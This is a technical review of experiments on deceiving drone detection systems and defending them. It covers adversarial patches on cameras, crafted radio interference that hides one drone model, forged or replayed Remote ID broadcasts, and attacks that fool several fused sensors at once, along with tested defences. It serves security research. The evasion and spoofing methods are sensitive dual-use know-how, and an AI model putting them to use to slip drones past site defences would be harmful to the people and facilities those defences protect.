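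An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a pattern to fool both the detector and the patch finder. Researchers have broken many defences for image classifiers in this way. The work described here did not test how well patch removal would survive such an attack on a drone detector. Fooling both programs should be harder than fooling the detector alone, particularly with a printed pattern. However, Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that printable patterns may already be hard for some patch finders to locate because they contain less of the fine detail that these programs look for.

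Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows how they work, but only for patches below a certain size. A pattern over the whole drone would probably not be covered.

Zhang and colleagues tried two other defences on their small classifier. The first divided the training data among three models, so that a defender could replace one if an attacker stole it. This made each model less accurate under attack (10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data). The second scrambled the pixels in a secret way, which made attacks much less effective but reduced normal accuracy by 20%. It also depends on the method staying secret.

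They also recommend analysing each image at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size often fails at another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, try to remove this weakness by optimising a single patch to work across a range of object sizes.

A conspicuous pattern may stop a network from recognising a drone, but basic motion detection can still find the drone as it moves against a plain sky. An operator looking at the picture would also see it. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of clothing that hides people from drones, uses patterns meant to be less conspicuous by blending into the surroundings. A complex pattern on a drone would be hard to blend into a clear sky.

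### Ordinary causes of error

Cameras miss many drones even when no adversarial pattern is present. The radar-aimed camera in the Department of Homeland Security test detected the drone on only 51% of opportunities. If a patch hid one in ten of the drones that such a camera would otherwise detect, the detection rate would fall to 46%. Misses unrelated to the patch would still be about ten times as common as those it caused.

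Weather can impair detection more than that. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness to images without patches, their detector's mean average precision fell from 56% to 34%. Unfamiliar objects and scenes also cause errors. One of RAND's models often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no patch. An unusual colour can defeat a detector without any optimisation, as Quaranta's plain white drones did. Training on more varied drones and backgrounds would address these failures directly, while removing patches would not.

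Birds, glare and clutter cause different errors. A distant bird covers as few pixels as a drone and can trigger a false alarm, while sun glare can wash out the drone and any pattern on it. Branches and buildings break up the drone's outline and add shapes that the detector can mistake for a drone. None of these patch experiments was designed to measure how often birds or glare mislead a drone detector, so their results can't show whether those problems are more serious than patches. An attacker may be able to use glare as well as a patch, because approaching with the sun behind the drone requires no knowledge of the neural network.

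## Experiments on radio receivers and Remote ID broadcasts

Radio receivers are unaffected by glare and darkness, and they can supply information that cameras and radars do not measure. The structure of a signal often reveals the drone's make and model, and a bearing to the controller can lead police to the pilot. *This new Ukrainian detector can 'see' what a Russian drone can* (Amir, 2026) describes a receiver that shows soldiers the picture from an enemy drone's camera. In a fused system, radio evidence such as a video link can establish that a radar track is a drone and not a bird.

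Finding the pilot is less certain than finding the drone. sUAS News' *AARTOS Hawk T1* (2026), a press release for an airborne receiver, describes ground receivers that detect an attack but cannot locate the operator behind a ridge two kilometres away. The manufacturer has an interest in stressing this problem, but hills do block radio signals.

Radio receivers cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing. Such drones include those that fly stored routes and now also those that exchange commands and video with the pilot through a fibre-optic cable. ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, warns critical sites that fibre-optic drones evade both radio detectors and jammers.

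Fusion software therefore shouldn't give a radio receiver's silence as much weight as an empty radar screen. In the earlier Bayesian example, silence from one sensor cut the odds of a drone by 89%. If half of the drones that concern the defender don't transmit, silence from the radio receiver should cut the odds by only 45%. Software that still uses 89% makes drones that don't transmit harder to detect.

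### Hiding one drone from a radio detector

Some radio detectors convert received signals into a spectrogram and pass it to the kind of object detector used on camera images. The object detector draws a box around each transmission and labels the drone model. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (December 2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues tested whether added interference could make such a detector miss one drone model.

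In one experiment, researchers trained five detectors on recordings of four drone models. They designed interference, much weaker than the drone's own signal, to hide one drone model while leaving the others detectable. An operator would probably notice jamming, but might not notice a single drone missing from a screen that still shows the rest.

The team first added the interference to recordings digitally. The table gives the average precision (1 is a perfect score) for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom.

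| Interference | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random noise of equal power | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Optimised with full access to the detector | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Optimised on substitutes for all five designs | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Optimised on substitutes for the other four designs | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

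Random noise had almost no effect, so the damage came from the design of the interference, not its power. An attacker who knew less about the detector did less damage, but still cut the score by a third or more. The results also varied between drones. With substitutes for all five designs, the score for the Mavic Pro fell to 0.23 on one detector but stayed at 0.90 or above on two others.

Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the interference in an office, with the Mavic 2 Zoom at distances of 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the Mavic's signals without interference and between 71.5% and 100% with it. In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, they missed at least 99% with interference. But they missed at most 18.3% of the other three drones' signals with interference, compared with at most 14.7% without it.

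These results look worse for the defender than the digital ones, perhaps partly because the measure is different. Average precision covers every confidence threshold, while in the over-the-air figures a signal counts as missed if its score is below 0.4. Some of the missed signals may still have received a low score. Lowering the threshold might recover them but cause more false alarms, which the team didn't test.

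The conditions were also easy for the attacker. The drones were switched on but not flying, and the target stayed on a fixed channel. The team adjusted the transmitter to match the interference level of the digital tests, and had substitute models for all five detector designs, trained on recordings from the same collection. A real attacker would face an unfamiliar product, a moving drone and much longer distances. The experiment shows that a crafted signal can still work after travelling a few metres through air, which no one has shown for radar classifiers, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed at an airport.

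The drone's signal can also still be received during the attack. A direction finder that compares the signal at several antennas doesn't need a neural network to recognise the drone, so it could still supply a bearing. In a city full of Wi-Fi, a bearing to an unidentified signal is weak evidence of a drone, but a radar track in the same direction would strengthen it. Gazit and colleagues suggest adversarial training and a search for abnormal radio signals as defences, but tested neither.

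### False positions and nonexistent drones

Remote ID is much easier to falsify, because the attacker doesn't have to fool a neural network. The United States and the European Union require drones, with some exceptions, to broadcast their identity, position and speed, and the control station's position. Drones send these messages about once a second by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, point out that the broadcast position comes from the drone's own satellite navigation, and that nothing in the message confirms that the transmitter is actually there.

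An observer also cannot tell whether a Remote ID message came from an aircraft or from a laptop or smartphone within radio range, as Wiethuechter (2024) explains in *DRIP Auth Formats*. Someone on the ground can therefore announce drones that do not exist, and a real drone over a power plant can broadcast a position outside the fence.

*TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses. A drone carrying contraband to a prison could broadcast the copied identity of a legitimate drone, so that guards hesitate to intercept it. During a flight ban near a stadium, an attacker could also replay the messages of an old, lawful flight and send the police after an innocent operator.

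A radar or camera can show that a reported drone does not exist by detecting nothing at the reported position, provided that the sensor can reliably detect a real drone there. Many sites have only a Remote ID receiver, so researchers have looked for evidence of false broadcasts in the radio signal itself.

### Comparing the reported position with the signal

A radio signal weakens with distance. Engineers commonly model the received power in decibels as

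$$r=\beta-10\gamma\log_{10}d+w,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the transmitter, $\beta$ depends mainly on the transmitter's power, $\gamma$ describes how fast the signal weakens and $w$ is random variation caused by obstacles and reflections. A receiver that knows $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can estimate the distance, but not well. With the values that Dickerson and colleagues use, a typical variation of 3.4 decibels makes a drone at one kilometre appear to be at about 700 metres or 1.4 kilometres.

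*GhostBuster*, by Keizer, Sciancalepore and Oligeri, reduces this error by combining several receivers and several messages. Each receiver estimates its distance to the drone, and a central computer combines the distances into a position. If that position differs from the reported one by more than a threshold distance, the system raises an alarm. The threshold is based on the errors the system makes when drones report their true positions.

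Keizer and colleagues used recordings of three drones that flew over a Dutch military site of 1.5 by 2.5 kilometres. With a single receiver and nine messages, the system reached a 95% detection rate only when the reported position was wrong by at least 2.5 kilometres, even for the easiest drone. With 12 receivers and five messages, the error needed to reach that rate fell to 364 metres for the easiest drone and 1,175 metres for the hardest. The site had supplied data from only one suitable sensor, which the team used to model the other receivers, so nobody has measured the performance of 12 real receivers.

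Even at 364 metres, a drone directly above a building could report a position 100 metres away and probably pass the check. It is more useful for exposing a drone that reports a position in another part of town.

An attacker could also change the transmitter's power. Keizer and colleagues argue that this can deceive a single receiver about the drone's distance but rarely several receivers, because with an ordinary antenna the signal rises or falls by the same amount at all of them. The differences in signal strength between receivers still show roughly where the drone is.

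### When the power is unknown

GhostBuster requires the transmitter's power and the rate at which its signal weakens with distance. Remote ID messages do not include the power, so Dickerson and colleagues treated both as unknown. A strong transmitter far away is then hard to tell apart from a weak one nearby, and the estimated position of a drone that broadcasts its true location can be off by two kilometres.

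In their simulation, six receivers formed a ring with a radius of 600 metres, and a drone reported a position 200 metres from its true one for 20 seconds. A rule like GhostBuster's, set to allow false alarms in 1% of cases, detected the falsification in 1% of cases, which is no better than random guessing. These conditions are harsher than those Keizer and colleagues designed their system for, but probably closer to what a receiver encounters with an unfamiliar drone.

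Dickerson and colleagues propose a test that compares received power with the reported positions, without estimating the drone's position. If the reported positions are true, the received powers should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the reported distances. The test looks for the deviations from that line that a small error in position would cause. It detected the same falsification in 67% of cases, with a false alarm in 1 in 1,000, or about once every five and a half hours of truthful flight. Even a test given the direction and size of the falsification in advance could detect it in only 85% of cases.

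A larger falsification is sometimes no easier to detect. When the reported position is very far away, its distances to all the receivers are nearly equal, so the unknown power and rate of weakening can account for most of the mismatch. In the least favourable direction, no test of this kind reaches 90% detection with 20 messages, however distant the reported position. Dickerson and colleagues call such a falsification undetectable, which slightly overstates the result, because their formulas give a maximum detection rate of about 82% for any test and about 26% for the one they propose. A rule that rejects positions beyond the broadcast's possible range would catch the most extreme cases.

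Longer observation helps, though the simulated drone flies 240 metres in those 20 seconds. Knowing the drone's transmit power would help more, since it would increase the worst-case evidence ninefold. Dickerson and colleagues suggest adding the power to the message, but an attacker could falsify that too. Using a certified power for each drone type would be safer, unless the attacker had also copied another drone's identity or modified the transmitter.

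Three receivers can never verify a hovering drone by this method. The receivers work best in a ring around the protected site, with a radius about equal to the distance at which the defender expects the threat. The drone then flies among the receivers, so its distances to them differ. Halving or doubling that radius requires 4 to 11 times as many messages. All these results come from simulations in which random variation is independent at each receiver, whereas real obstacles often weaken several signals at once.

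A signal's direction and a drone's motion provide evidence that doesn't depend on signal power. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification*, simulated a base station with 64 antennas that received messages replayed by drones that weren't at the reported position. Their software compared the reported position with the signal's direction, Doppler shift and strength, and with the drone's predicted motion. It also counted the transmitting antennas, since a replaying device may have a different number from the drone it imitates. Combining these checks detected replayed messages better than signal strength alone. The paper plots the trade-off between detection and false alarms but gives no single accuracy figure.

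Hardware tests are only beginning. *Detecting Falsified UAV Telemetry* (Ward, Isaacson and colleagues, 2026) presented preliminary simulations in September and described receivers that would check the strength, direction and Doppler shift of real broadcasts. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a related team at the same university (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) simulated delivery drones that pool their signal measurements to locate a drone broadcasting a false position and fly around it. This reduced near-collisions, but the simulation assumed that identities were genuine and transmitter power was fixed.

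### Authenticating the messages

US rules do not require cryptographic proof that a Remote ID message came from the holder of a registered key. The main technical standard for Remote ID offers digital signatures as an option, but its method for checking them needs a live internet connection. The final version of Wiethuechter's document, published in June 2024 as *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, addresses this with messages that observers can assess offline, as long as they contact a registry from time to time.

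Small drones also have little spare computing power. Veara and colleagues measured signing on a cheap processor of the kind used in add-on Remote ID transmitters. One signature took 1.2 seconds, which is too slow to sign a message every second, and filled 139 of the 255 bytes that the standard allows for authentication. But they used 512-bit keys, and the shorter keys common elsewhere would presumably make signing faster.

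Their alternative, TBRD, took 10 milliseconds and 68 bytes. The drone uses a secret key to compute a short code for each message, then reveals the key in the next message a second later. Receivers store the message, wait for the key and recompute the code. Copying the revealed key doesn't help a forger, because receivers reject any message sent after its key was revealed. Before take-off, the pilot's phone generates the keys and registers a value derived from them with a trusted server, so receivers can check that the keys belong to a registered flight.

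Veara and colleagues simulated four drones that used Remote ID to avoid collisions. Five fake drones were enough to make all four change course. With TBRD switched on, the four ignored ten fake drones because the attacker could not register any keys.

The method has practical drawbacks. For one second, a receiver cannot distinguish a forged message from a real one. Clocks must be closely synchronized, someone has to run the server, and a thief who extracts the keys from the phone can impersonate the drone for that flight. The prototype also left out the secure transfer of keys from phone to drone. Adoption may be the bigger obstacle, because as long as lawful drones are allowed to send unauthenticated messages, a defender cannot treat a missing code as proof of an attack.

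Authentication also doesn't protect against a registered pilot who falsifies the drone's position. Dickerson and colleagues note that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. A defender needs authentication to detect invented and copied identities, and signal measurements or another sensor to detect false positions.

### Microphones

There appears to be no published test of a deliberate attack on an acoustic drone detector. The nearest study, *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025), concerns a drone that navigates by the sound of its own propellers. Sound from an external loudspeaker caused the drone's software to miscalculate its position, but the attack required full knowledge of the model. The study also presents a way to reconstruct the interfering sound, which helps to undo its effect.

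*SirenAttack* (2019) did not involve drones, but it extended adversarial examples to several kinds of audio software, including programs that classify everyday sounds. A neural network that recognises the sound of propellers is probably vulnerable too, but it is unknown how well an attack would work across a hundred metres of air with noise from wind and traffic.

An attacker could plausibly trigger a false alarm in a system with one microphone by playing a recording of a drone through a loudspeaker, without needing an adversarial example. Several microphones could show that the sound comes from the ground. Pitch is another check, because a drone flying past at 15 metres a second sounds about 4% higher than normal as it approaches and 4% lower as it leaves. A recording of a hovering drone lacks that change unless the attacker adds it.

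Hiding from microphones is probably easier than deceiving them, because their range is short. *BeephoniX develops sensor that detects drones without radar* (Van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that a Dutch and a Swedish company are jointly developing an acoustic sensor to detect drones from a distance. A microphone with a longer range would be more useful against radio-silent drones, but it would also pick up more of the sounds that could mislead it.

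## Experiments that attack several sensors or the fusion network

A common argument for sensor fusion is that an attacker would have to deceive every sensor at once. This argument relies on the assumptions that sensors fail independently, that the fusion network uses all of them, and that the system detects conflicts between their readings. Researchers have tested each assumption on self-driving cars rather than drone detection systems. Many of these cars carry a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points.

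Little research covers attacks on fused systems, even for cars. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, of which only seven concerned fused systems. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

### One object, three sensors

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one type of object could deceive a lidar, a camera and a radar together. The researchers drove a test car towards a parked car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Without an attack, the lidar detected the parked car in 97% of frames, the camera in 99% and the radar in 100%. If the lidar and the camera failed independently, both would miss the car in about one frame in 3,300.

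The team then placed two small objects of this type near the parked car. The objects altered the camera image and the lidar points and weakened the car's radar echo, without transmitting anything. The lidar now detected the car in 4% of frames, the camera in 7% and the radar in none. The system counted the car as detected if any one sensor reported it, the hardest rule for an attacker to defeat, but it still missed the car in 90% of frames. An attacker can make sensors fail together even if they fail independently in ordinary use, by searching for the cases in which they do.

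That search required the attackers to know all the detection models and to simulate the approach on that stretch of road beforehand. In 100 recorded scenes with simulated objects, the full method hid the car 94% of the time. When the team chose the objects' positions at random and optimised everything else, it hid the car 1% of the time, so stray objects are very unlikely to have the same effect.

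The attack also weakened at close range, where the system detected the car in 24% of frames between 10 and 5 metres. These detections were too late and too sporadic to prevent a collision. When the team fed them into Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving program, the simulated car hit the parked one in both test scenes.

One comparison in the same study supports the usual argument for fusion. An earlier object, designed to fool cameras and lidars, cut detection to 1% for the camera and 51% for the lidar. The radar still detected every car, so the fused system missed none. An unaffected sensor can protect a system completely if a detection from that sensor alone is enough for the system to act.

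### Networks that depend on one sensor

A feature-level network learns during training how much to use each sensor. If one sensor is enough for most training examples, the network may learn to make little use of the others. Zhu and colleagues measured this reliance by attacking one sensor at a time and recording how much the fused confidence changed. The table gives each sensor's share of the total effect, with a dash where a system doesn't use that sensor. In the cascaded systems, one sensor's detections determine which parts of another sensor's data the network processes.

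| System | Fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | Feature-level | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Only the decision-level system used its sensors about equally. The shares are approximate because they also depend on how well the team's attack worked on each sensor. A sensor with a small share can still be a vulnerability. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents attacks on camera-lidar networks through the camera alone, although the camera is the less important sensor in those networks.

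*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of this dependence in five camera-radar algorithms, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. The researchers corrupted recorded data from one sensor at a time, without using knowledge of the algorithms. Strong motion blur in the camera images reduced the mean average precision of both object detectors by 25%. Errors of 200% in the radar's distances reduced it by only 4% and 8%, and removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by 3%. For one of the distance estimators, the same blur multiplied the average error by five, while the worst radar corruption raised it by 13%.

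These algorithms resist bad radar data partly because they make little use of radar. Such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar measurements that match. This removes many false radar points, but it also means the detector can't use radar to find an object that the camera has missed.

The 25% figure probably understates the problem because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six on the cars that recorded this dataset. At their strongest settings, nearly all of the eight kinds of camera corruption left a detector with about the same score. Most likely, the remaining detections came from the other five cameras, and the intact radar helped detect few of the objects in front.

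An older simulation showed a similar imbalance between camera and lidar. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues added a simulated object to the roofs of cars in recorded scenes. They had full access to the detection model and counted an attack as successful if the model missed the car or reported one that wasn't there. On the larger of two datasets, an object optimised against both sensors succeeded in 49.8% of cases, one optimised against the camera alone in 49.6%, one optimised against the lidar alone in 15.3%, and a random object in 9.2%.

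Tu and colleagues also attacked a model that used only lidar and succeeded in 32.6% of cases. Adding a camera therefore made the system harder to attack through the lidar but easier to attack overall. On the smaller dataset, the overall success rate was nearly the same with lidar alone (33.2%) as with both sensors (34.7%).

### How one sensor's error spreads

A simplified fusion network shows how a bad sensor can affect the contribution of a good one. Suppose the network computes the score

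$$z=w_c\cdot f_c+a(f_c)\,(w_r\cdot f_r)$$

and reports a drone if $z$ is above zero. Here $f_c$ and $f_r$ are the camera and radar features, and $w_c$ and $w_r$ are learned weights. The factor $a$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the radar counts. The network calculates it from the camera features, for example to ignore radar echoes where the picture shows only trees.

If each sensor contributes 2 and $a$ is 1, the score is 4 and the network reports the drone. If an attacker changes the camera features so that the camera contributes −3 and $a$ falls to 0.2, the score becomes −3 + 0.2 × 2 = −2.6, and the network misses the drone although the radar data hasn't changed. The attacker has added false evidence from the camera and suppressed true evidence from the radar, and the formula doesn't limit how negative the camera's contribution can become.

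Corrupted image features can also end up in the wrong place. The model that Tu and colleagues attacked gives each lidar point the image features from the spot where that point appears in the picture. Objects that are close together in the picture can be far apart in reality, so corrupted features from the object on the roof became attached to lidar points a long way behind it, and the model reported cars there. Such errors were more likely because a lidar scans continuously while a camera captures a single instant. A drone detection system could make a similar mistake if a drone and a distant aircraft were in almost the same direction.

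Decision-level fusion can limit the damage from an attack because each detector processes only its own data. This works only if the fusion rule restricts what one sensor can contribute and suits the main threat, whether that is hidden drones or false ones. The remaining sensors must also be good enough to detect the drone by themselves. In the Department of Homeland Security test, the radar paired with a radio receiver was not.

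Feature-level fusion can still outperform a single sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares camera-only, lidar-only and fused versions of the same object detector. On clean data, the fused versions scored a mean average precision of 0.35 and 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the camera and 0.24 for the lidar. They also generally kept more of their accuracy when an attacker with full access altered one sensor's data.

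Combining the sensors earlier did not make the detector more fragile. The version that merged the raw inputs resisted attacks on the whole image better than the version that merged features near the end, and the two performed about equally under other attacks. How far an error spreads therefore depends on what the network has learned to rely on, as well as on the stage at which it combines its sensors.

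### False data that fits the picture

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether fused systems detect inconsistencies between camera and lidar data. The simulated attacker could add false lidar points but couldn't affect the camera and knew nothing about the software. When the points imitated a car without regard to the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four camera-lidar networks. The fourth was easier to deceive, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

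The team then placed the false points in line with a real car, in front of or behind it. The camera could not measure distance, so its image of the real car matched the false points as well as the real ones. This deceived all the networks. For real cars 15 to 40 metres away, the attacker could nearly always produce a false car. At 35 metres, the attacker could also make every network but one miss about half of the real cars.

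In these figures, a car counts as vulnerable if at least one of many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so an attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often. In a hardware test, Hallyburton and colleagues produced stable false points at distances they could control, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the transmitter and the target car moving.

Fusion thus detected a contradiction between its sensors, but it could not verify a quantity that only one of them measured. A drone detection system has the same limitation if its camera is next to its radar.

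Deleting detections that look inconsistent can create another weakness. One lidar defence rejects a detected car if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, because a real car would block them. Hallyburton and colleagues added false points behind real cars, and the defence rejected some of those cars as fake. The attack worked in about 40% of cases at 50 metres.

Zhou and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using past frames to determine which sensor is wrong when two disagree. Software would predict the current scene from those frames and rely on the sensor whose data is closer to the prediction. A false target that drifts slowly enough to pass a tracker's own test would probably pass this one too.

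### Training against attacks

Adversarial training helps fused networks but can have side effects. Wang and colleagues trained their detectors on attacked camera images and found that this often made them less robust to attacks on the lidar. The network may have learned to rely less on the camera and more on the lidar. More surprisingly, training on attacked images also made the version that merged raw inputs less robust to most attacks on the camera itself. That version's accuracy on clean data fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

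The team then trained the networks on attacks against both sensors at once. This joint-channel training avoided some of the side effects. The version that merged raw inputs became slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar cloud. Against lidar attacks confined to the cars, all the jointly trained networks did worse than the original ones. The tests attacked only one sensor at a time, so they do not show how joint training would perform against an attack on both.

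Training worked much better for Tu and colleagues, who trained and tested against the same kind of realistic object, which affected both sensors consistently. They also tried feature denoising, which adds layers to the image network to smooth out unusual features.

| Defence | Missed cars | False cars | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| Image compression | 43.2% | 9.5% | 49.6% |
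| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.6% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

Adversarial training alone reduced the overall attack success rate to 15.0%. With denoising added, average precision on clean data fell from 84.6% to 84.0%. The combined defence prevented more than 90% of the misses but only about a third of the false detections. The team attributes the difference to the mismatch between pixels and lidar points, which training does not correct.

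The two studies suggest that the effect of adversarial training depends heavily on which attacks are used in it. Wang and colleagues got their worst results when they trained with attacks that could change every pixel, which no physical object could do. Training with attacks confined to the cars caused less harm. Tu and colleagues warn that a network trained against one kind of attack may not resist another. Both studies used models that are now old.

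Later work shows the same limits. When Zhu and colleagues retrained their system to be less sensitive to objects in the most damaging positions, their attack's success rate in the recorded scenes fell from 94% to 50%. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) uses a driving simulator to study newer models and concludes that even those with several sensors have limited resilience.

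### When one sensor aims another

The cascaded system RRPN comes closest to how many drone detection systems work. Its radar proposes regions of the picture, and its neural network looks for objects only in those regions, so the camera cannot correct the radar when it misses an object. The radar accounted for 99% of the effect in the test of dependence. When Zhu and colleagues attacked the system, its detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

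The same applies when a radar physically turns a camera. If the radar misses the drone, the camera never points at it. If the radar gives the wrong direction, the camera may point at empty sky. With a three-degree field of view, an error of more than 1.5 degrees puts the drone outside the picture.

An error in range can have the same effect if the camera stands apart from the radar. Suppose a drone is 1,500 metres directly in front of a radar, and a camera stands 200 metres to the side. The camera must turn 7.6 degrees inward to point straight at the drone. If a false echo makes the radar report 2,000 metres, the software turns the camera only 5.7 degrees. The drone is then 1.9 degrees from the centre of the picture and just out of view.

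An empty picture may therefore mean either that the radar has reported something that doesn't exist or that the drone is real but somewhere else. Software that treats every empty picture as a false alarm would miss real drones whose position the radar got wrong. The software could search the surrounding sky before dropping the track, but a wider view makes the drone smaller in the picture.

False radar targets also use up the camera's time. If a camera spends five seconds on each of 20 targets in random order, and only one is a real drone, it takes an average of 48 seconds to reach the drone. A drone moving at 10 metres a second flies about 480 metres in that time. A second camera that scans the sky without instructions from the radar would reduce dependence on the radar, though it would cover a wide area slowly or in little detail.

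### From roads to the sky

Attacking a drone detection system differs from the road test in several ways. The road test took place within 30 metres of a parked car, and the attacker could prepare objects for that approach. A drone may be a kilometre or more away, and it tilts and turns. In open sky, the attacker can usually attach objects only to the drone itself, which can carry little extra weight. Patterns that fool a camera also become too small for it to resolve at long range.

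A small drone's echo is already weak, which makes hiding from radar easier in one respect. But by the fourth-power law, halving the echo shortens the detection range by only 16%. That may gain an attacker a few seconds, but it is unlikely to keep the drone hidden all the way to the fence.

Open sky also makes it harder to create a false target that matches the camera image. On a road, the attacker can nearly always line up the false target with a real car. In clear sky, a radar phantom has no matching image unless the attacker lines it up with a real drone, a bird or an aircraft. The missing image helps the defender only if the camera can see that far and is pointing in the right direction. At night or in low cloud, it is weak evidence that the radar target is false.

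The sensors also play different roles in cars and in drone detection. Car networks often rely on cameras, which is why bad radar data did so little damage in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. In drone detection, a radar or radio receiver usually finds the target first and the camera confirms it, so false radar data would probably do more harm than the car results suggest.

The tendency of trained networks to rely mainly on one sensor probably carries over from driving to drone detection, since it comes from the training rather than from the driving task. The radar-microphone network described earlier got nearly all its accuracy from the microphone. A developer can check for this without designing an attack by replacing one sensor's data with noise or a recording of empty sky and measuring how many drones the system still detects. The developer should also test plausible but false data, because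 a network that copes well with an obviously failed sensor may still make errors when a sensor's false data looks real.

The risk that one object misleads several sensors also applies to drone detection, even if the object isn't optimised to do so. A bird or a decoy can mislead a radar and a camera at the same time.

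## Experiments on making fused drone detection robust

Developers can make a fused system harder to deceive by training it to work without some of its sensors, weighting sensors by reliability, checking them against each other, or asking a person to confirm the result. Researchers have tested several of these defences on recorded drone data, but most of the tests used noisy or missing data rather than deliberate deception.

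### Training on damaged and missing data

The radar-microphone network built by Ganganath and colleagues had a perfect score on clean data, but noise with only about 1/250 of the signal's power reduced its accuracy in identifying the drone model to 60%. The perfect score may also overstate the network's accuracy on clean data. The team collected 2,048 samples of each drone, and one radar recording contains 256 frames, so if each sample is one frame, eight recordings would supply all the samples of a drone. The test set was 15% of the data, and the paper doesn't mention keeping whole flights out of training. Frames taken 40 milliseconds apart look almost alike, so a random split would have tested the network on near copies of its training data.

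Randomly withholding sensor inputs during training can prepare a network for sensor failures. The network has to detect the drone from the remaining inputs, which discourages it from depending on one sensor. *M3F-UAV* (2026) combines this method with a gate that classifies each sensor's input as normal or failed. The system removes failed inputs before fusion, and the network can work without them because it has trained with missing inputs.

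The gate learned from simple simulated failures, so it should recognise a blocked camera or a dead receiver. A convincing false echo looks like normal data, so the gate would probably accept it. An attacker might even cause the gate to discount a working sensor by making it look broken.

Fallback rules have a similar problem. The system in *A Camera-Cooperative ISAC Framework for Multimodal Non-Cooperative UAVs Sensing* (2026) relies on past radio echoes when the camera loses sight of the drone. If the echoes fail, it uses the camera or the most recent echo, which soon goes out of date. A drone 500 metres away, crossing the line of sight at 10 metres a second, moves from the centre of a camera's three-degree field of view to its edge in 1.3 seconds.

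Training on deliberate attacks is another option, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that hardening one sensor can weaken resistance to attacks on another. Joint-channel training is meant to solve this problem.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

A system can reduce a doubtful sensor's influence instead of removing the sensor. Golovchits and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on three sets of drone recordings. One set combines video, sound and radio data for detecting whether a drone is present. During testing, they added noise to the video and sound but not to the radio data.

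One existing method used a learned gate to weight each sensor. During training, the gate learned to rely on video alone. The method scored 100% on clean data but only 61% with noise, less than the 64% it would have scored by always answering "drone". The radio data was intact throughout, but the gate gave it no weight.

The team also tried evidential outputs with different fusion rules.

| Fusion method | Accuracy, noisy video and sound | Accuracy, all three noisy |
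|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 61.4% | – |
| Learned fixed weights | 92.4% | – |
| Evidential outputs, averaged | 97.2% | 65.7% |
| Evidential outputs, Dempster-Shafer | 97.5% | 63.9% |
| Evidential outputs, Dempster-Shafer, uncertain sensors switched off | 91.8% | – |

Evidential outputs with plain averaging beat the best existing method by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 11 points, because the 1,320 test segments came from only 33 independent clips. The method also replaced learned weights with an average, so the evidential outputs may not account for the whole gain.

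Dempster-Shafer fusion scored 0.3 points higher than averaging, a difference well within the range of chance. Its probabilities matched its actual accuracy better than averaging's did, but simply rescaling the scores of the fixed-weight method produced equally good probabilities.

When the noise also covered the radio data, both rules almost always output "drone". The high accuracy in the main test therefore depended on having one clean sensor.

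Switching off uncertain sensors lowered accuracy by 5.7 points at the chosen settings, which left sensors out 27% to 32% of the time. It saved no computing time, because the software still processed every sensor's data before deciding which to ignore. The best of 664 settings raised accuracy by 0.9 points, but the team found that setting on the test data, so the gain is probably too optimistic. Even without noise, the system ignored the microphone for 54% of segments, and accuracy fell from 99% to 97%.

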